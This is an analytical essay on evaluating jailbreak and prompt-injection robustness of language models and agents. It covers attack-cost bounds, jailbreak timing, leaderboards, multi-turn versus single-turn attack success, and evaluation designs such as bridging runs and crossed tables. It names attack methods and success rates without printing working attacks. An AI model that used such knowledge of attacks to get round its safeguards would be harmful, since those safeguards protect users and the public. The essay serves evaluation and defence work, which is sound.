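If no attack works, the sum of the $w_v$ is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI therefore replaces the sum with $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3, because an expected count of up to three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding none. The resulting "over $14,200" is a statistical lower bound, not the amount FAR.AI spent, and it applies only to random search with these techniques. Three successes per 1,000 would still mean roughly 300,000 working attacks among the more than 100 million valid combinations.

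The bound is doubtful. Prices per attempt differ between models, yet FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for all twelve combinations of model and domain that did not break, whether or not the attacker uses the screening. Under the formula, an attacker whose attempts all fail makes about eight attempts per attack with screening and 103 without it, so the bound with screening should be about a thirteenth of the bound without it. If $14,200 is right without screening, the bound with screening is about $1,100. That is 19 times Grok 4.5's $58, compared with 245 times under the published figures.

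The evidence supports the ranking of the models much better than the size of the gap. FAR.AI varied the settings of its cost model, and the ranking never changed. The same 1,500 attacks produced counts of universal jailbreaks ranging from none to hundreds, which is also strong evidence for the ranking and doesn't depend on prices. But FAR.AI used only static attacks, leaving out methods that adapt to the target's responses, which it considers particularly effective against the most robust models.

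FAR.AI ran the same attacks on some older models, which allows a fair comparison between versions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. Grok 4.3 had ten in biology and Grok 4.5 had none, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other domain. FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear and to revise the attacks and methods periodically. It has not said whether it will rerun older models after a revision.

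### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures an attacker's effort in time. The institute tested the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

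The figures are correct, but they describe only two systems, and AISI does not name them or say whether the same company made both. Companies differ widely even at a single point in time. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, puts the time needed at about 30 minutes for some of the latest models and about five hours for others. If the two systems came from different companies, a tenfold gap could be unrelated to the six months that passed.

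The two times also cover different work. The ten minutes covered finding and applying an attack that was already public, but not the time someone else had spent developing it. The seven hours included inventing a new attack. If the first company had blocked that one public attack, breaking its system might have taken hours too.

The testers' growing experience probably biases the comparison in the other direction. They had six more months of practice by the second test, and Davies says that attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time the defences improve. With only the skills they had at the first test, the testers might have taken even longer on the second system.

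The safeguards had also changed, and that is the improvement AISI wants to show. It credits new layers of protection, such as monitors that check conversations as they happen, and more work on fixing universal jailbreaks quickly. These layers can protect against some kinds of misuse much better than others. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The comparison is therefore good evidence that at least one company had made its biological safeguards much harder for experts to break, but it can't establish a rate of progress for the industry. AISI cautions that progress can look rapid or slight depending on the systems and kinds of misuse measured, and it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

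### Rankings that keep adding models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers far more models, with 54 in each of its chemical and biological tests. The score is the chance that an attack breaks the model in one attempt. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% on the chemical test and 6.2% on the biological one, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% and 2.9%. This rate measures something different from FAR.AI's count, because a model can score an excellent 1% even if one attack in 100 always breaks it.

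Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This is an advantage over public prompt collections, though testing a hosted model still sends the items to its developer's servers. The attacks come from Gray Swan's public competitions, so the bias against models that people attacked there may also affect these tests.

Gray Swan tested the 54 models with the same procedure but not all at once, because models join the tracker as companies release them. Each chart has its own measurement date. Gray Swan publishes a log of changes, and the "2.0" in the name of its prompt-injection benchmark is a sign that readers should not mix those scores with earlier ones. It does not say on the tracker's front page whether it reruns older models when the items, attacks or graders change.

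The testing company Artificial Analysis introduced its Safety Index on December 1, 2026 in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight, so it is not an attack success rate. Four of its five component tests are adapted from public evaluations, and the fifth applies common jailbreak techniques.

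Counting harmless requests keeps a model that refuses everything from ranking first, but it also means a model can score higher while giving more harmful answers. Suppose refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80. A model that managed 85% on both would score 85, even though it complied with 15% of harmful requests instead of 10%.

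At launch the index covered 56 models. Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their developers' services, with whatever filters those include, and ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since someone who downloads a model can leave the classifier out. But a gap between a proprietary model and an open-weight one may come from the filters rather than the models.

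Artificial Analysis plans later versions of its index with subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks. It does not say in its introduction whether it will then rerun the models already listed. The launch article keeps the original results and links to a separate live leaderboard, so readers can at least tell the first scores from later ones.

### What the same test leaves unequal

The same attacks can work much better against one model than another. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared 15 hosted models under single-message attacks and attacks spread over several turns. Multi-turn attacks had a success rate more than 54 percentage points higher than single-message attacks against Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, but a lower one against all three of Amazon's Nova models. A ranking based on only one kind of attack would therefore have favoured some models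 even though all 15 were tested identically. Results also depend on settings, as turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn rate by about 45 points.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, scores each system with and without jailbreaks and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". This shows how much the attacks raise the failure rate, but a model that already fails often has less room to get worse. If one model's failure rate rises from 40% to 50% under attack and another's rises from 2% to 20%, the first has the smaller gap but is far more dangerous. The gap is therefore useful only when reported with both failure rates.

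Hosted models can also change while keeping the same name. FAR.AI measured how often models complied with requests to persuade people of harmful ideas, and shared its results with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It later reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in service afterwards made far fewer such attempts. Comparing a later model with the earlier result would therefore mean comparing it with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that was no longer in service.

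The leaderboard may well have the same effect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and FAR.AI gave them an unredacted report before publication. If Google then blocked the 1,500 attacks in that report, rerunning the test on Gemini 3.1 Pro would measure the repaired service, and a low score might reflect only those repairs. An outsider who sees only the model's name and its responses can't tell when such a repair took place, so each score needs the date of the test.

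Many testers also work with the companies they assess. Gray Swan sells developers private red teaming and safety training, which it advertises in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks it had drawn up with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both make models. Davies describes working with OpenAI and Anthropic to defend against the attacks his team found, and AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

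A developer that has trained its models against a tester's attacks may improve more on that tester's benchmark than against other attackers. This isn't evidence that anyone altered a score, and the training probably makes the models safer. Gray Swan hides the models' names in its competitions, which keeps participants from favouring a company but doesn't remove the advantage of having trained against its attacks.

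Results from a tester with different clients and attacks are a better check. In *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), a monthly report from the security vendor F5, Claude Fable 5 entered a separate leaderboard in first place for security and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom. These placements support the top and bottom of FAR.AI's ranking, though F5 sells its own security products.

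## Designs and reporting rules that make a difference interpretable

FAR.AI tested its four models within three weeks. Most comparisons span months or combine separate papers, so they depend on what the earlier evaluators recorded. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logged data were not detailed enough to reanalyse. They also found that papers often define attack success rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from their released code.

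### What researchers and governments recommend

Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to begin with a threat model that specifies what counts as success, the population of harmful requests, and the attacker's resources and information. For a customer-service agent, success might mean revealing another customer's address, the population might be all requests for private records, and the attacker might have 20 messages and no access to the model's weights. The evaluator then states the estimand for each rate and checks that comparing the two estimands would support the claim. Chouldechova and colleagues also ask evaluators to confirm that answering each base prompt would count as a success, and to measure the grader's errors for each target model and attack.

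Beyer and colleagues recommend larger datasets, full documentation of chat templates and numerical precision, and attacks matched on effort or success rate. They also want attack software to store every attack as text that a user could type, because even widely used versions of GCG often let through strings that no user could type. They recommend grading with at least two popular graders and a hand check. They would grade the model's complete response, since cutting it off at a fixed length can change the verdict, and sample several responses at realistic settings instead of always taking the most probable tokens.

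They also want peer review to enforce these rules. Conference organisers would set requirements for each subfield, and reviewers would reject papers that did not meet them.

Government guidance is voluntary and was not written for red teaming. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on AI 800-2, a draft on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on this draft but explicitly excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results. Some of its advice still applies to red teaming, such as that evaluators who revise a test as they go should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

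NIST's companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, recommends that evaluators state the assumptions behind their analysis. It demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST applied them to 22 models on three benchmarks and got narrower intervals than simple averaging gives, but the method requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but they answered the same question more consistently on the first task than on the second. This distinction also matters in red teaming, because repeated attempts succeed on far more prompts when a model's refusals are inconsistent.

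### Where the recommendations conflict

Beyer and colleagues would allow a small, fixed subset for development but expect the full dataset for any main claim. The Network asks evaluators to balance statistical power against cost, and calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. The answer depends partly on whether the claim concerns only the prompts tested or harmful requests in general.

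The proposals also differ on graders. Under the Network's rule, scoring criteria and graders should always match across models, versions and dates. Chouldechova and colleagues object that a matching grader can still make more mistakes on one model than on another. Correcting for this means adjusting the two models' rates differently, which looks like a breach of the Network's rule. An evaluator can satisfy both positions by first publishing the rates from one shared grader, then the corrected rates with the human labels used to correct them. The Network itself wants automated scoring checked against human judgement on a representative sample.

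The Network is more flexible about prompts and settings. It would keep them constant to test whether one prompt works better on a certain model, but would let evaluators adapt them to find each model's best performance, which is also the purpose of adaptive attacks.

### Bridging runs

The simplest design changes one thing at a time. When a developer replaces a test and a model together, it can still separate the two changes with a bridging run:

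1. Rerun the old model on a sample of the old test, to check that it still gets roughly its published score.
2. Run the old model on the new test, with the settings and attempts planned for the new model.
3. Run the new model on the new test.

The difference between steps 2 and 3 is the model comparison. The difference between steps 1 and 2 shows how much harder or easier the test became for the old model. Anthropic made the step 2 measurement when it retested Sonnet 4.5 on its newer coding suite, and the result reversed the conclusion a reader would have drawn from the two published scores.

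A bridging run is also worthwhile when only the testing software changes. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that more than two dozen programs run and grade AI benchmarks, and that scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face traced conflicting scores for the same Llama model on the same benchmark to differences between these programs. A security team that updates its testing software between two model releases could easily mistake such a gap for a change in safety.

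### A crossed table of models and attacks

A paper that introduces an attack often tests it on newer models than the earlier attack was tested on. A crossed table reports results for both attacks on both generations of models. For example, a study could give each attack the same number of attempts on the same 200 base prompts and use one grader to score all the responses.

| Target model | Old attack | New attack | Gain |
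|---|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Old model B | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| New model C | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| New model D | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Average | 25% | 40% | 15 points |

The new attack gains only on the old models, A and B. The average gain over the model pool (the set of target models in the study) is 15 points, but none of the four models shows a gain of that size. If a later study dropped A and B as outdated, the average gain would disappear, even though no attack or model had changed.

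The error could be even worse if the results came from separate papers. Suppose the first paper tested the old attack on models A and B and reported 35%, and the second tested the new attack on models C and D and reported 15%. The new attack would look much weaker than the old one, even though it does at least as well on every model.

The table also shows that the new models' safety advantage depends on the attack. Their average rate is 20 points lower than the old models' under the old attack and 50 points lower under the new one. Both figures are valid, but reporting only the second would make the advantage look more general than it is.

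The evaluator subtracts one gain from the other to test whether the gain differs between generations. Here the difference is 30 points, with a 95% interval from about 22 to 38 if the eight results are independent. The difference is less certain than either gain because it combines the errors of both. Estimating the difference as precisely as a single gain generally takes about twice as many prompts.

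Gains in percentage points can mislead when the models start from very different rates. Suppose an attack raises one model's rate from 10% to 20% and another's from 40% to 60%. The second gain is twice as large in points, but in both cases the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rise by a factor of 2.25. A mixed model of the kind NIST describes can work with odds. For the crossed table, it could take the form

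$$\log\frac{p_{ima}}{1-p_{ima}}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_a+\gamma_{ma}+u_i,$$

where $p_{ima}$ is the probability that attack $a$ succeeds on model $m$ with base prompt $i$. The terms $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_a$ represent the model's general vulnerability and the attack's general strength, $u_i$ represents how easily the prompt breaks, and $\mu$ sets the overall level. The term $\gamma_{ma}$ measures how much better or worse an attack does on a certain model than those general effects predict. In the invented table, the new attack's gain on C and D is zero in both points and odds, so the conclusion does not depend on the scale.

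The table doesn't show why the gain disappeared. The developers of C and D may have trained them on the new attack after its publication, or the attack's author may have tuned it on A and B. An evaluator could test the second explanation by retuning the attack on C with the same effort. If the rate then rose well above 20%, the original result mostly reflected which models the author had tuned the attack on.

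### An unchanged reference model

Evaluation conditions can change unintentionally. A company may update the hosted model used as the grader, or a new software version may format conversations differently. An evaluator can detect such changes by running an unchanged reference model on both dates. A downloaded model with saved weights and settings is a better reference than a hosted model, which may change under the same name.

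Suppose the old model scored 40% in January, the new model scored 30% in July, and the reference model went from 50% to 45%. Since the reference model is the same, its five-point fall must come from chance or from the test. Subtracting that fall from the apparent improvement gives

$$(30-40)-(45-50)=-5\text{ points}.$$

Subtracting the reference model's change works only if the change in the test moved every model's rate by the same number of points, which can easily be false. Suppose the January grader caught every true success but also counted 10% of failures as successes, and an update eliminated those false positives. The measured rate of a reference model with a true rate of 50% would fall from 55% to 50%. That of a much more robust model, with a true rate of 5%, would fall from 14.5% to 5%, because it has more failures for the grader to miscount. After subtracting the reference model's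 five points, the more robust model would still appear to have improved by 4.5 points, even though it had not changed.

The correction also adds noise. If each measurement uses 200 prompts and the four results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the corrected difference runs from an 18-point improvement to an 8-point deterioration. A reference model is therefore more useful for detecting drift than for correcting for it. If its rate moves by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should look for the cause, starting by regrading the saved January responses. The evaluator could also use several reference models, some about as robust as the models under test, to see whether the drift affects them equally.

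In human red teaming, a reference model can also reveal changes in the attackers. If the July team breaks it more often than the January team did, the July attackers may be more skilled. They may also have had six months to learn the reference model's particular weaknesses, in which case the increase in its break rate would overstate their improvement on other models.

### A reporting table

Readers can check these designs only if authors publish enough detail. The table below lists the minimum to report for a claimed difference and applies it to a result from Maple and colleagues, in which PAIR's authority template outperformed its logical-argument template on Mistral-7B.

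| Item | What to report | PAIR templates on Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Dated version, settings and safeguards | Mistral-7B-Instruct. Missing: version, system prompt, temperature |
| Base prompts | Identifiers and method of selection | 100 HarmBench prompts, spread over seven harm categories in proportion. Missing: identifiers |
| Attacks | Where they came from | Templates released with the original PAIR paper, reworded by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
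| Effort | Attempts, stopping rule and compute | One stream of three rounds. Missing: stopping rule, compute |
| Grader | Version and error rates | HarmBench's classifier, identified by its exact name. Missing: error rates on these responses |
| Results | Successes over totals | 69/100 and 55/100 |
| Difference | Paired difference with interval | 14 points. Missing: how many prompts changed each way, interval |
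| Excluded runs | Number and reasons | Missing |

Maple and colleagues wrote their paper to argue for fuller reporting, and they publish the rate for every configuration they tested, which few authors do. The gaps in their reporting are therefore probably no worse than is typical of the field.

Some of the gaps affect the conclusion. The three templates together broke 88 prompts, so the logical template broke at most 19 that the authority template did not. Depending on the actual number, the exact McNemar p-value for the 14-point difference is between 0.0001 and 0.07, so the authority template could be clearly better than the logical one, or the evidence could be inconclusive. Maple and colleagues must have had the prompt-by-prompt results to calculate the combined coverage, and publishing two more numbers would have shown which is true.

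Excluded runs matter most for defences, because a defence can crash the system it protects. Suppose an agent crashes in 20 of 100 cases and the attack succeeds in 8 of the other 80. The attack success rate is 8% if crashes count as resistance and 10% if the evaluator excludes them. The gap grows with more crashes, and a defence that crashed the agent every time would have a 0% attack success rate if crashes counted as resistance.

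### A test plan and its limits in PACE

Li and colleagues follow many of these rules in *PACE*, their October 2026 paper on a defence for AI agents. They fixed their policies, settings and test cases before the final runs. PACE has three layers. The first blocks actions that untrusted data could have influenced. The second checks whether the user's request authorises the action's effects, and it can restore actions that the first layer blocked. The third, boundary adaptation, works at the point where the agent's action would run, and Li and colleagues credit it with limiting refusals. Li and colleagues tested all eight combinations of these layers on the same 1,167 cases, which gave 9,336 results. These are some of their results for the 198 AgentDojo cases:

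| Layers in use | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Blocking untrusted influence | 0% | 13.6% |
| Checking authority | 0% | 64.6% |
| Boundary adaptation | 33.3% | 76.8% |
| All three | 0% | 67.2% |

The completion rates show that the blocking layer reaches a zero attack success rate largely by preventing the agent from working. The first two layers look equally good if only attack success rate is reported.

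Li and colleagues ran the undefended agent in the same testing software as the defended versions instead of reusing an old result. This serves the purpose of a bridging run. The figures for the complete defence come from saved records of their main experiment, so the two ends of the comparison come from different sessions. This probably matters little, since both used the same local model, cases and settings.

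They also avoid several claims that their data do not support. No attack succeeded on two of the test sets even without a defence, and they state that these results do not show which layers are useful. Several partial versions match the full defence on security, so they do not claim a unique security benefit for the full combination. The authority layer switches on several mechanisms at once, so they attribute its effect to those mechanisms together. They had planned exact McNemar tests with a correction for multiple comparisons, but they report only point estimates for the layers and claim no significant differences between them.

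Li and colleagues say in their summary that the defence lowers performance on ordinary tasks by at most three points. They acknowledge that this limit does not hold in the paired cases from another benchmark, AgentDyn, where completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. They also withdrew an earlier count of 65 completed tasks out of 280, because it came from the first forty rows of each results file instead of the planned sample.

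The paper gives no figures for how often its graders agree with one another or with people, and its main tables have no intervals. The adaptive test, in which no attack beat the defence in 30 cases, included only cases where the harmful action exceeded what the user had authorised. Li and colleagues label the test accordingly, but a reader could easily miss how much this narrows the result. The adaptive test included none of the 254 combinations of user task and attack, out of AgentDojo's 629, that pass the authority check by their audit.

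### Objections

Cost is the most immediate objection. Beyer and colleagues note that PAIR can draw up to 60 responses from the target model for each base prompt, plus as many from its helper model. With 100 prompts, a crossed table of two models and two attacks could need 24,000 target responses if both attacks used that many, twice as many as comparing the attacks on one model. Maple and colleagues argue that fuller reporting adds little cost because authors have usually run the extra configurations already. But they skipped commercial models because testing every configuration would have been too expensive, so the objection partly applies to their own study.

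Much of the reporting table takes almost no extra work, since authors already have the version names, counts and settings. Bridging runs take more computation, but an evaluator can limit this by running the old model on a random sample of the new test and comparing both models on that sample. The field may also save money overall, since later groups would have fewer old attacks to rerun.

Withdrawn models are a harder problem, because an outsider cannot rerun a model that its developer has shut down, whatever the budget. The best remedy is to make the bridging run while both models are available. Once one has been withdrawn, an evaluator may still be able to link the results through a third model that was run on both tests. Suppose A scored 40% and B scored 30% on the old test, while B scored 50% and C scored 35% on the new one. Adding the two differences suggests that C's rate is 25 points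 lower than A's. This assumes that A and B would also differ by 10 points on the new test, and the crossed table shows how badly such an assumption can fail. If no model was run on both tests, the evaluator should publish the two rates without calling the difference an improvement.

Publishing attacks can help people misuse them, and it lets developers train on the test. Most of the reporting table can be completed without the text of an attack. Li and colleagues replace harmful payloads in their public release with harmless stand-ins that preserve the structure of each case. Their records also include hashes of the instructions given to the attack generator and the grader. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Publishing hashes of the attacks would let two teams confirm that they had used the same ones without revealing them. Outsiders would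 still have to trust the results or get the attacks privately, so the most dangerous tests will remain harder to check.

Beyer and colleagues consider the objection that machine learning has often progressed despite flawed metrics. They cite evidence that model design improvements developed on one dataset often work on others too. Image generation also advanced rapidly while researchers criticised its standard measures for being biased and not matching human perception. Researchers have likewise kept producing useful ideas about attacks and defences.

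This is a good reason not to reject every imperfect experiment. It is a weaker defence of a claim that one model is safer than another, because a field can improve over many papers even when individual comparisons are wrong. Anyone could also see whether generated images were getting better, but a developer cannot see attacks that nobody has tried. Beyer and colleagues give a closer precedent. After a decade of research, the problem of adversarial images remains largely unsolved, which they attribute partly to faulty evaluations that hid which defences worked.

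One view is that language is too ambiguous for any fixed definition of a successful jailbreak, so researchers can only keep refining their graders. If so, old results are harder to compare with new ones, and researchers have more reason to save responses for regrading.

### Adoption

Most of the evidence on adoption concerns new guidance rather than whether authors follow it. Beyer and colleagues report that some conferences, including NeurIPS and ICLR, have begun to include reproducibility in their guidelines, but that few papers on jailbreaks give any measure of uncertainty. Many authors still write their own software for running attacks, even though shared tools exist. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to inflexible and unreliable tools, and to an academic system that gives little credit for maintaining them.

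Governments have moved towards common advice more quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the July guidance as the first from the Network, which includes the United States, the European Union and Japan. ISED, Canada's industry department, has since set out disclosure principles in *What information should AI evaluators share?* and calls them consistent with the Network's guidance and NIST's. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, including agents, with comments open until December 18. Common names for attacks would make it easier to report which one an evaluator used.

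The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more demanding. According to the Network, its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result comes from the stated cause, which would be hard to demonstrate for a before-and-after claim with an unreported change of grader.
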